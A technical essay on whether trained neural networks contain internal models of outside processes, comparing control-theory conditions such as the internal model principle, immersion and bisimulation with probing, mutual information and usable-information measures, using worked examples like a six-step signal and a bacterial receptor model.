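The function φ is the second system's own rule of motion, and r is its readout. The first property is the homomorphism condition for smooth motion, and the second makes the readout produce the required control input. Bin and colleagues call the combination of τ, φ and r a steady-state generator.

In the example with the squared signal, the step-by-step equivalent of τ sends (c, p) to (c², (c − p)², p²). One update of the signal turns these three numbers into (c − p)², p² and c², as the ring does. The map is not injective, because it sends both (2, 1) and (−2, −1) to (4, 1, 1). The controller doesn't need to distinguish these two states, because they require the same control inputs from then on. Immersion preserves everything about the exosystem that affects the required control input, and may discard the rest.

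An internal model candidate is a system with an input that moves like the generator when its input is the required control. If its rate of change is ψ(η, u), where η is its state, the condition is

ψ(τ(w), r(τ(w))) = φ(τ(w)).

One simple design sets ψ equal to φ(η) plus a multiple of u − r(η). The added term is zero when the actual control input equals the readout, and otherwise corrects the candidate's state. The system is only a candidate because the equation doesn't ensure that the loop will settle, so a second component, the stabilizer, must bring the plant and candidate to the motion on which the error is zero.

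In linear systems, one can design the internal model first because its required frequencies are known in advance to be those of the exosystem. Bin and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in some nonlinear designs, in which the stabilizer must suit the internal model, but the internal model must generate an input that depends on the stabilizer. They also report a proof that no controller with finitely many state variables can keep the error at exactly zero under completely unstructured changes to a nonlinear plant. The guarantee of p copies for linear systems therefore doesn't fully extend to nonlinear systems.

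Immersion is a more realistic criterion than a full copy because it includes only what the task requires. It is also more permissive, because φ and r can be any smooth functions of the right kind, and almost any large enough stable filter admits an immersion with a suitable readout. For a trained network, one must also choose which output takes the place of the control input, and different choices can require different internal models of the same outside process.

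### Finding the model without first locating a controller

All these conditions assume that someone has already separated the controller from the plant. The model can be in the plant instead of the controller. A plant that adds each control input to its previous state is an integrator, and a controller that responds only to the present error can bring it exactly to a constant target. Francis and Wonham rule out reliance on the plant by requiring regulation to continue when the plant changes. That requirement has no clear meaning without a boundary between plant and controller.

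Sontag treats the system as a whole, with an outside signal d as its input and a regulated output y that tends to zero. The system contains what Sontag calls an output-driven internal model if an invertible smooth change of coordinates divides its state into two parts, z₁ and z₂, with

rate of z₁ = f₁(z₁, z₂) + d g₁(z₁, z₂)

rate of z₂ = f₂(y, z₂)

y = κ(z₁).

The outside signal enters only the first equation. The second part, z₂, receives only the output y, which is zero when regulation is perfect. z₂ must be able to generate every signal in the class, through some readout, even when y stays at zero. Since y measures the remaining error, z₂ can be thought of as a best guess at the outside signal, and y is used to correct that guess.

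Sontag's theorem guarantees such a division under several assumptions. The output must reflect sudden changes in d, so its derivative of some fixed order must depend directly on d at every state. The outside process must keep returning close to where it started, which allows constants and oscillations but excludes steadily rising signals. Two further conditions ensure that the change of coordinates exists everywhere. Linear systems satisfy them automatically, but Sontag considers them "quite strong" for nonlinear systems. Without them, the division may hold only near one state, or z₂ may also receive derivatives of y as inputs.

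For the main step of the proof, suppose that y stays at zero while d continues to act. Then every derivative of y is also zero, including the lowest-order one that depends directly on d. In the new coordinates, that derivative is b(z₁, z₂) + a(z₁, z₂)d, where a is never zero. Because y and its derivatives are zero, z₁ is zero, so d must equal −b(0, z₂)/a(0, z₂). The outside signal d is therefore a function of z₂ alone, and z₂ evolves by its own rule.

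For linear systems, the internal model appears through a division of polynomials, which the six-step controller illustrates. In that loop, the error is always the signal's current value, minus the previous value, plus the one before that. If z stands for one step forward in time, the error equals the outside signal multiplied by (z² − z + 1)/z². The numerator is the rule that the six-step signal satisfies, which is why the error vanishes. Dividing z² by z² − z + 1 gives 1 with remainder z − 1, and the relation can be rewritten as

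error = signal − (z − 1)/(z² − z + 1) × error.

The fraction is the original controller's response to the error. The division recovers this response from the loop's overall behavior, without information about which part was the controller.

In Sontag's model of *E. coli*, the outside signal is a constant concentration of a chemical, and the hidden integrator is the total concentration of receptors. Let x₁ be the concentration of free receptors, x₂ the concentration of receptors with the chemical attached, and d the concentration of the chemical. The equations are

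rate of x₁ = a₁ − a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ − a₄x₁d

rate of x₂ = a₅ − a₆x₂ + a₄x₁d.

The regulated output is the gap between the receptors' usual activity and their present activity:

y = a₁ + a₅ − a₂x₁ − (a₆ − a₃)x₂.

Adding the first two equations cancels the terms with d and leaves exactly y, so the total x₁ + x₂ integrates the output.

For example, let a₁, a₂ and a₆ be 2, and a₃, a₄ and a₅ be 1. Activity is then 2x₁ + x₂, and its usual level is 3. When d is 1, the system settles with x₁ and x₂ both at 1, so the total is 2. If d jumps to 6, free receptors quickly bind the chemical and activity falls below 3. The output becomes positive, so the total starts to rise. The system settles again with x₁ at 0.5 and x₂ at 2. Activity is back at 3, but the total is now 2.5. With these values, once the system has settled, the chemical's concentration d equals 5/(3 − total) − 4, so it can be calculated from the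 total alone.

In this model, the assumption about detecting changes fails only if free and bound receptors are equally active. Activity would then depend only on the total, whose equation doesn't involve d, so the bacterium could not react to the chemical.

The hidden variable need not be a sum. Bin and colleagues apply the theorem to a common biochemical circuit in which a signal d promotes both an output v and a substance s that inhibits the output. With all constants set to 1, s changes at the rate d − s and v at the rate d/s − v. For any constant positive d, v returns to 1. The original equations contain no feedback from v to s, and neither variable integrates the error. But v − ln s changes at the rate 1 − v, so it integrates the error.

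This freedom to choose coordinates suits trained networks, which have no marked boundary between plant and controller, but it also makes the search harder. In the bacterial model, trying weighted sums of the variables would reveal the integrator, but in the biochemical circuit no weighted sum works, so the search would have to include logarithms.

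## Can the condition be written down for a neural network?

Applying the condition to a network means deciding what counts as the exosystem, the state, the update, the input and the target set. These choices are fairly clear for a recurrent network but less clear for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A network without memory has hardly any internal dynamics to compare with those of the exosystem.

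### What plays each part

For a network that predicts the next value of the six-step signal, the exosystem is the process that produces the values. There is no plant because the predictions don't affect that process. The regulated error is the difference between the actual and predicted next values, and the target set contains the combined states of signal and network in which this error is zero. If the process is random, no network can predict every value, so the closest equivalent of zero error is for the network's predicted probabilities to match the true ones.

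When a network also acts, the analyst must decide which process its state might model. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the environment's response to any actions, the agent's response to any observations, and the sequence the two produce together. In their example, an agent gets an unreliable report about a hidden coin at each step and can either toss the coin again or leave it alone. An agent that left the coin alone for a long time could form ever finer estimates, so a model that covers every course of action needs infinitely many states. But a controller that never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row reaches only finitely many estimates. A network trained on data from that controller could predict that data as well as possible with finitely many states, and would look incomplete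 only when compared with the unrestricted environment.

A recurrent network's state is its hidden state, the activations it carries to the next step. Its update computes the next hidden state from the current one and the new input. A state-space model is a recurrent network whose update is linear in the state, so the matrix equations for linear systems apply to it most directly. In some designs, though, the matrices change with the input.

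A transformer reads text in pieces called tokens, and each new token is one step. At every layer, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and it uses the keys to look up relevant values when it processes later tokens. This cache is everything the transformer carries from one step to the next, but it is awkward to use as the state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats a language model's state as the token sequence and its update as adding a token to the end, and calls this update trivial. The cache is closed in the same trivial way, because the old cache and the new token always determine the new cache, whatever the network has learned. The cache also grows with every token, so it never repeats. Each phase of the six-step signal therefore occurs with many different caches, and there is no map from phases to caches, just as there was none for the controller with an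 unused switch. An analyst can instead choose a smaller summary as the state, such as the last layer's activations at the latest token. A transformer can fail the closure condition for such a summary.

A feedforward policy maps the present observation to an action and stores nothing, so only the loop it forms with the world can have a state. Suppose a plant stores the last two control inputs, and a policy reads both and outputs the latest input minus the previous one. Starting from (2, 1), the loop generates the six-step signal. The plant provides the memory and the policy provides the rule, so neither alone contains a model of the signal.

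| Part of the condition | Recurrent network or state-space model | Transformer | Feedforward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exosystem | Process that produces the inputs | Process that produces the text | Outside process that acts on the plant |
| State | Hidden state | Cached keys and values, or a chosen summary of activations | None in the network, only the plant's |
| Time step | One input | One token | One observation and one action |
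| Update | Present hidden state and new input give the next hidden state | New token adds entries to the cache | Plant's update, with the policy choosing the control input |
| Input | Next value or observation | Next token, from outside or from the network's own output | Present observation |
| Target set | Combined states with correct predictions or zero regulated error | Combined states with correct next-token probabilities | Combined states with zero regulated error |
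| Closure of the full state, given the input | Automatic | Automatic | A property of the loop only |

### Observations that keep arriving

The main obstacle is that the classical condition concerns a controller that runs by itself once the error is zero, whereas a predictor keeps receiving a changing signal however good its predictions are. The cruise controller in gusty wind has a similar problem, because it must keep reacting even while the speed is within its margin. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, a blog post about whether the principle applies to agents, considers counting small errors as zero, but questions whether this works for every system, because the neglected errors might grow in a chaotic one.

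For a network whose predictions are exactly right, the obstacle disappears. Let F(h, x) be the network's next state, where h is its present state and x the new input, and let r(h) be its prediction of x. On the target set, x equals r(h), so the next state is

F(h, r(h)),

which depends on h alone. This is Wonham's error feedback condition, and any recurrent network that predicts a signal perfectly satisfies it.

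Two small networks show that this makes the condition very easy to satisfy. The generator network holds the signal's current and previous values, (c, p), and updates them to (c − p, c) without any input. The copying network stores the last two inputs, and its readout subtracts the older from the newer to predict the next. On the target set, both networks move from (c, p) to (c − p, c). But if the copying network's input changes to zero, its state is (0, 0) two steps later, while the generator network continues the signal. Like the driven filter, the copying network becomes a generator only if its readout is connected back to its input. A language model has such a connection when it writes text, because each token it produces becomes its next input.

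This solution fails when the process is random or the network observes only part of it. Observations then provide new information even to the best possible predictor, so its state has to depend on them, and the definition of a model must allow for inputs.

### Maps between systems with inputs

In the definition that Baltieri and colleagues proposed in 2025, a map between two systems with inputs has two parts. One part, k, converts states of the first system into states of the second. The other, ℓ, converts inputs, and may take the first system's state into account. The homomorphism condition becomes

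k(next state from x and i) = next state from k(x) and ℓ(x, i),

where x is a state of the first system and i is an input to it. The left side uses the first system's update and the right side uses the second's.

The input translation ℓ may need to depend on the state. For example, the state of a robot in a corridor is its position and the direction it faces, and its inputs are "forward", "backward" and "turn around". A simpler system stores only the position and has the inputs "left", "right" and "stay". "Forward" means "right" when the robot faces right and "left" when it faces left, so no fixed translation of the inputs would work.

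The driven equation for linear systems, T S = G T + B U, is also a map of this kind, in which T converts the states and U supplies the inputs. But the second system counts as a model only if, in every state of the first system, the first system's inputs translate into every possible input of the second. So only a system without inputs can model the six-step signal, and a driven network follows the signal but doesn't model it in this sense.

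Actions fit the definition better than observations do, because the environment receives them too. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state a condition for agents that learn to control simulated machines, such as a pole on a moving cart. These agents have an encoder, which turns past observations and actions into an internal state z, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next internal state from z and the next action. The two form a faithful latent world model if, after some fixed number of steps:

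- the dynamics model's prediction always equals the internal state that the encoder computes from the next observation;
- equal internal states always correspond to equal environment states.

The two requirements are the homomorphism condition, with actions as inputs, and injectivity. The dynamics model doesn't receive the next observation, so it can't satisfy the condition by copying that observation. Injectivity is a strict requirement because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want a model that could serve any task in the environment. This rules out the coarser models that Baltieri and colleagues accept.

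Most transformers have no separate dynamics model. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add one during training, a small network that predicts the transformer's last-layer activations at the next token from the current activations and that token. If the prediction is exact, which they call transition consistency, the activations satisfy closure with tokens as the input. They prove that if the activations also give the right probabilities for the next token, the activations form a belief state, a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full history would. This holds because one can read the next token's probabilities from the activations, update the activations with each possible token, and repeat.

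Ordinary training rewards only correct next-token probabilities, and a network can produce those without closure. Suppose a transformer's last layer contains nothing but its prediction for the six-step signal. That prediction is 1 at two places in the cycle. After the 1 arrives, the next prediction must be −1 at one place and 2 at the other. The old activations and the new token are the same in both places, so they don't determine the new activations. The transformer can still predict perfectly because it can look up earlier tokens.

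### Systems that are never surprised

Bisimulation compares two systems through pairs of states and doesn't require a map. Weinstein and colleagues consider a robot with internal states and an environment that produces a sensor reading in each of its states. They label each internal state with a reading as well. A starting environment state and a starting internal state are bisimilar if there is a collection of pairs, each with one environment state and one internal state, such that

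- the collection includes the starting pair;
- whatever action the robot takes, a pair in the collection leads to another pair in the collection;
- the two states in each pair have the same reading.

One internal state may appear in several pairs, and so may one environment state, so the two systems can differ in size.

A surprise, in their sense, occurs if two courses of action leave the robot in the same internal state but with different sensor readings. In one of their examples, the robot can step left or right along a corridor of four cells, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It senses green in the leftmost cell and white in the others. Suppose it remembers only its last step and the reading just before that step. After a white reading and a step to the left, it will see green if it was in the second cell and white if it was in the third, although its memory is the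 same in both cases. A robot that keeps track of its cell avoids such surprises.

Weinstein and colleagues prove that if the robot and its environment can get from any combined state to any other, the robot is never surprised exactly when their starting states are bisimilar, with each internal state labeled by the reading that accompanies it. Most of the proof is choosing the collection of pairs, which consists of all those that the robot and environment can reach together. It includes the starting pair, and every action leads from one reachable pair to another. The readings match exactly when no internal state ever occurs with two different readings, which means the robot is never surprised. The definition of surprise uses only internal states and readings, so one can check for it without access to the environment's state.

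However, the result is too permissive for transformers. Weinstein and colleagues point out that a robot that stores its entire history is never surprised in any environment, because different histories always lead to different internal states. A transformer's cache has the same property. The theorem as stated doesn't cover a growing record, because such a record never returns to an earlier state, but the same collection of reachable pairs shows that the record is bisimilar to its environment. We therefore can't infer anything about what a transformer learned from the bisimilarity of its full state.

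Obtaining a real copy of the environment requires merging histories. Weinstein and colleagues use sufficiency, which is closure with actions as input. Any action must take all members of a group to the same next group. They first group everything that gives the same reading, then split the groups only as far as sufficiency requires. In the corridor, the readings separate cell 1 from cells 2, 3 and 4. A step left takes cell 2 to cell 1 but takes cells 3 and 4 elsewhere, so cell 2 needs its own group. Another step left then separates cell 3 from cell 4. The result has four groups and the same updates as the corridor. They prove that applying the procedure to the robot's sequences of actions gives the same answer as applying it to the cells, which the robot can't see.

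Very little sensing may be enough. In another example from Weinstein and colleagues, a robot arm with three joints gets a single click in one position and no other feedback. If its internal states always predict the click correctly, and no smaller set of states could, they form an exact copy of the arm's possible positions, including the limits that obstacles impose. Weinstein and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions and conclusions are very strong, and that sufficiency is unrealistic. The full procedure works on an infinite tree of action sequences, which no robot could compute. They propose looking for weaker conditions that keep only the information relevant to a task.

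### Internal states as beliefs

A Bayesian filter keeps a belief about a hidden state that changes over time. At each step, it predicts the change and uses the latest observation to correct the belief. Baltieri and colleagues show that an internal model in the control theorist's sense is a special case, in which the observations make no difference to the belief. In their account, a belief is just a set of possible states, without probabilities. The model's present state corresponds to a set of outside states, which an observer can interpret as the model's belief.

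The memory that stores the last two values of the six-step signal but drops their overall sign is an example. At ±(2, 1), the interpretation assigns it the belief that the signal is at (2, 1) or (−2, −1), and one step later the belief that it is at (1, 2) or (−1, −2). Observing the sign once would be enough to rule out one of the possibilities for good, but the memory's beliefs always include both. The interpretation is still consistent because it attributes to the memory a less precise description of the signal, in which the sign may flip at any step. Under that description, the present sign gives no information about the next one, so ignoring it is correct. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of a system without inputs has an interpretation of this kind. They conclude that Bayesian filters are the more general notion of a model, since most Bayesian filters use their observations,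 as most networks do.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the requirement that the controller run by itself. They interpret each internal state as a belief, which is a set of environment states. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the reading allow, but it may include others, which amounts to forgetting. They prove that an agent can keep the combined system within a set of good states, from a suitable start, exactly when it has an interpretation of this kind in which it always believes its goal is met. The proof takes a set of good combined states that the system never leaves once inside. Each internal state's belief is the set of environment states paired with it there, and these beliefs update consistently because the system stays inside the set.

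The theorem needs few assumptions because its notion of a model is weak. The memory that holds only the latest value of the six-step signal fails closure, but it has consistent beliefs. At 1, its belief includes (1, 2) and (1, −1). When −1 arrives, only (−1, 1) is possible, but the new belief also includes (−1, −2), because the memory no longer holds the 1. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has a single state and a belief that never changes, and call its model trivial. A feedforward policy's beliefs can change, because their framework counts its latest observation as its state, but those beliefs never draw on anything earlier. Virgo and colleagues regard a model as something an observer attributes to a system, constrained by the system's real dynamics. Finding a consistent belief map for a trained network is therefore only a start, and the interesting question is how much the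 beliefs depend on the network's state.

### A state that is present and used

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from research on probes, small models that read a variable off a network's activations. They consider a world W, an observation function α that turns states of the world into input data X, and a network f that turns X into outputs Y. They divide the network's computation into two stages, f₁ from X to the activations Z and f₂ from Z to Y. Z contains a world model M if there are functions φ from W to M and g from Z to M such that

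g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every w in W.

In their illustration, a robot vacuum cleaner sees a living room through a camera, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. Reading this position from the network's activations must give the same result as working it out directly from the room.

Without restrictions, any g would satisfy the equation, since one could define φ as whatever g produces. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Linear functions are a common choice for g. When the world has no exact description, they suggest choosing φ from functions that a person can understand. In one of their examples, a network predicts the next character in product reviews, and one of its neurons tracks whether the reviewer is pleased. Here g picks out that neuron and φ is a human reader's judgment of the review.

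They add several conditions to exclude trivial cases and to describe how the network uses the model.

- **Learned.** No equally simple function can read M directly from the input. When input and activations differ greatly in size, they suggest a comparison with a random function in place of f₁.
- **Emergent.** No equally simple function can read M from the output. A network trained to label sentiment obviously has to represent sentiment.
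- **Causal.** M determines some varying aspect of the output. Setting the sentiment neuron to zero made the network write negative reviews, and setting it to one made it write positive reviews. If M determines the whole output, the model is causally complete.
- **Local.** The equations may hold only for part of the world, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most one can expect of general-purpose systems.

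The equations need hold only approximately, and a rough match then indicates a model that explains part of the network's behavior.

The "learned" condition is stricter than it looks. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Takens that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the state of a smooth system with n variables. A network that receives a long enough series of readings may therefore have the whole state in its input already. The copying network fails the condition because its state is just two of its inputs. Now suppose the generator network receives two values of the signal at the start and then runs by itself for 100 steps. Each step applies the same matrix, so its state is still a linear function of those two values. If the simple functions are the linear ones, the generator network fails too, as does every linear internal model of this kind,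 including those that control engineers build on purpose. The condition tests whether the network transforms its input in an interesting way, not whether it can carry a state forward.

Z also differs from a state in control theory. For a transformer, Li and colleagues let Z be one layer's activations at all the tokens so far, so every path from input to output passes through Z. A state must lie on every path from past to future, which for a transformer requires including the keys and values at every layer.

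They also reject behavior as a sufficient test. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proves that one can compute a model of the environment from a sufficiently general agent, even one that acts partly at random. This result shows that the agent contains the information in the model, but it doesn't identify a part of the agent's state that evolves as the environment does.

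Li and colleagues' definition doesn't require this either, because it doesn't involve a next state. The network only has to represent the world's current state in a nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Suppose a network represents only the latest value of the six-step signal, and its output depends on that value. This network satisfies the basic definition and the causal condition, even though the value has no update rule of its own.

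If M has an update rule μ, then φ(w) always determines its own next value. If g also reads φ(w) correctly at every step, its readings must follow μ on ordinary data. The control theorist's diagram then commutes on that data whether the network computes the next state or, like the copying network, copies it from the input. Seeing the readings follow μ is therefore no further evidence of an internal model. Distinguishing the two cases requires withholding or replacing the observations.

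The homomorphism condition also has a gap. It concerns only states and updates, so a part of a network could follow the exosystem exactly and have no effect on the output. Li and colleagues' causal condition excludes such a part. An analyst can require both that part of the state follows the exosystem's rule without help from new observations and that the output depends on that part.

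## How does this differ from probe accuracy and mutual information?

Researchers look for world models with probes more often than with homomorphisms. A probe is usually a trained classifier (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*), and its accuracy is the share of new cases it labels correctly. For a continuous variable, researchers usually report R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe's predictions explain.

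Mutual information measures the same kind of link in bits, without choosing a particular probe. If Y is the outside variable and Z is the network's state, it is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures how uncertain Y is before anyone looks at the network. H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | Z). Every probe gives a lower bound on it, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

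Probe accuracy and mutual information compare the outside variable with the network's state at a single moment, while the homomorphism condition compares the rules by which they update. Suppose an analyst records both the variable and the state at 1,000 steps, then shuffles the order of the records. Probe accuracy and mutual information stay exactly the same, but nobody can check the homomorphism condition from the shuffled records, because they no longer show which state followed which.

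### Two networks with the same states

The generator network applies the signal's rule to its own state, while the copying network stores its last two inputs. As the six-step signal 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 arrives, both networks go through the same six states (c, p) at the same times.

If the six phases of the cycle are equally likely, the phase has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Each network state occurs at only one phase, so the mutual information between state and phase is the full 2.58 bits in both networks. A linear probe can also decode the phase perfectly from either network, because the six states lie on an ellipse, and for each state some weighted sum of c and p is larger there than at the other five.

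A memory that holds only the latest value does worse. The values 2 and −2 identify the phase, but 1 and −1 each leave two possibilities, so one bit of uncertainty remains in four of the six cases. This memory carries 1.92 bits about the phase, and the best possible probe is right four times out of six.

The table adds the ring that generates the squared signal 4, 1, 1 and so follows the six-step signal only up to its sign.

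| | Generator network | Copying network | Latest value only | Ring for the squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about the phase | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.92 | 1.58 |
| Best probe's accuracy on the phase | 6 in 6 | 6 in 6 | 4 in 6 | 3 in 6 |
| Present state determines the next on recorded runs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Keeps following the signal with the input cut | yes | no | no | yes, up to sign |

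A system can hold more information about the outside world without having a better model of how that world changes. The latest-value memory scores higher than the ring on both probe accuracy and mutual information, but only the ring has an update rule that matches anything about the signal.

The generator and copying networks differ only once the input stops, when the generator continues the signal and the copying network drops to zero within two steps.

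The same difference appears in the matrices. The copying network's matrix G has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), since it moves the latest value into second place and contributes nothing to the first. Applying G twice to any state gives zero, so both of its eigenvalues are zero. S has no zero eigenvalue, so the copying network satisfies only the driven equation. The generator network's matrix is S itself, so it satisfies T S = G T with T as the identity.

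### Three grades of evidence

These differences suggest three grades of evidence that part of a network models an outside process. A variable is readable if a probe can recover it from the network's state. It is closed on recorded runs if its present value always determines its next one while the network receives its usual input. It is closed with the input cut if it also keeps following that process's rule after the input stops. The copying network reaches the second grade and the generator network the third.

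Checking closure on recorded runs adds little if a probe already reads the exosystem's complete state without error. It adds more when the probe reads only part of that state, such as the signal's latest value.

A commuting diagram that an analyst fits to passive recordings is evidence of closure only on the recorded runs. Such a diagram commutes exactly for the copying network, even though the exosystem performed the subtraction that produced each new value.

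Including the input in the fit doesn't solve the problem. On these runs, the input always equals the latest value minus the previous one. For any number b, the formula

new value = b × input + (1 − b) × (latest − previous)

therefore fits the recording perfectly. Setting b to 1 describes the copying network, and setting it to 0 describes the generator network. No amount of further recording of the same kind would favor either.

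Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare recordings from brains and networks. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) argue for comparing how states change instead of how they are arranged. Their method fits a linear update to each system's recorded states, then measures how far apart the two updates are after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. In one test, they trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Comparing the shapes of the networks' activity separated them by architecture, while comparing the updates correctly showed that their dynamics were nearly identical. Another test gave three systems with different dynamics inputs chosen to make their average paths look the same. The method could still distinguish them because random noise kept pushing their states slightly off those paths,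 like a series of small experiments. The copying network has no noise, so its recordings contain no such disturbances.

That method ignores inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) extend it in *InputDSA* by estimating two matrices, one for the system's own update and one for the effect of its input. In one simulation, they paired two update matrices with two input matrices and observed only 2 of each system's 20 variables. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the new method scored 0.94 at grouping the systems by their own update, compared with 0.6 for the method without inputs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two contributions can be intractable when the input is a linear function of the state, as it is in the copying network.

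Leaving out the input can create the appearance of internal dynamics. *Intrinsic dynamic shapes responses to external stimulation in the human brain* reports that models of brain recordings contain spurious recurrent connections if they don't account for what the person sees and hears. *BRAID* (2025) similarly finds in simulations that ignoring the input can cause errors in the estimated eigenvalues of a system's own update.

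### Information that was already in the input

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible relabeling of a network's states. Replacing the copying network's six states with six arbitrary code words would still preserve 2.58 bits about the phase. Processing also can't add information that the input lacked (the data-processing inequality). The last two values of the signal already carry 2.58 bits, so any network that receives them and keeps them distinct has all 2.58 bits, whatever else it does with them.

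Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a researcher with a perfect probe of the language model BERT would learn about the language but nothing about the network. BERT turns each sentence into a list of activations. Different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

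Networks that resemble the copying network are common. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, trained small transformers and state-space models to predict one variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They then trained decoders to recover the two variables that the networks never received. Takens's theorem explains why this is possible. The state-space models gave better reconstructions than the transformers even before training, so some of the decoders' success came from the architecture and the input history. Training improved the reconstructions in both types of network, and networks with better reconstructions tended to make better predictions, with a correlation of 0.76 for nonlinear decoders.

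*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that in single-layer transformers trained on nonlinear systems, attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier inputs, reconstructs the state, and the rest of the network learns a map from that state to the next value. The copying network has the same two parts, a window of inputs and a readout. Such a network may well have learned the outside rule, but the rule is in its readout and isn't used to update its state.

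A network can also have the right update rule but carry almost no information about the signal. Suppose the signal occasionally skips a step at random. The copying network is back in step after two more inputs, but the generator network can't correct for the skip because it receives no input from the signal. Over a long enough run, every offset between the generator network and the signal becomes equally common. The network's state then carries almost no bits about the phase, and a probe trained on the whole run is right barely more than one time in six, even though the network's update rule still exactly matches the signal's. Controllers avoid this problem by using the regulated error to correct their copy.

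### Control tasks

Probing researchers have developed their own remedies for misleading results. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network represents. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing each word's label. They define selectivity as part-of-speech accuracy minus control-task accuracy.

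A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second.

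Pimentel and colleagues reject part of this reasoning. They argue that if the aim is to measure information, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. They also object to penalizing memorization, because it is part of knowing a language. They instead compare the network's activations with a simpler representation of the same words. For labeling grammatical relations in English, BERT's activations gave about 12% more information than a representation of each word without its context, and the gain was smaller in the ten other languages they tested. They concluded that the useful question is how easy the information is to extract, and left it to others to define ease of extraction rigorously.

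Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control.

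No control task can distinguish the generator network from the copying network. The two have identical states at every phase, so any probe with any set of labels performs equally well on both.

### Limiting what the reader can compute

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give ease of extraction an exact definition. They begin with intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, which is ordinary mutual information, the messages reveal the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them. To a reader without that power, they are nearly useless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear ones, and define

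I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

Here H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V achieves with access to Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) is the mutual information between Y and Z. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed error of fixed variance, the difference is R² multiplied by the variance of Y.

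The six-step signal shows how much the choice of reader matters. Given only the latest value, an unlimited reader gets 1.25 of the 1.92 bits in the next value. A linear reader's best guess is half the latest value, which explains 25% of the next value's variance. Given the last two values, the linear reader explains all of it.

Usable information differs from mutual information in ways that suit the study of networks. Processing, such as decoding, can create it, so a layer can make a variable more available than it was in the input. It also depends on direction, because predicting Y from Z may be easier than predicting Z from Y. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated reliably from limited data if V is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional variables. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead limits the data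 from which the reader learns, and its measure can also increase with processing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to comparisons between networks.

Even a linear probe may be too powerful if the network is wide. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth variable from enough random features. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights and about 100 hidden units. They recommend also testing the reverse direction, by measuring how much of the activations' variance the variables explain. At 1,024 units, the variables explained 99% of the variance in a network trained to report them under a penalty on large weights, and about 20% in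 the random network.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a vision model, on drawings with people and animals at known positions. A linear probe predicted the positions with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. With random weights, the positions explained 2%, so training had clearly produced some structure. The researchers note that a general-purpose vision model can be expected to represent other things as well.

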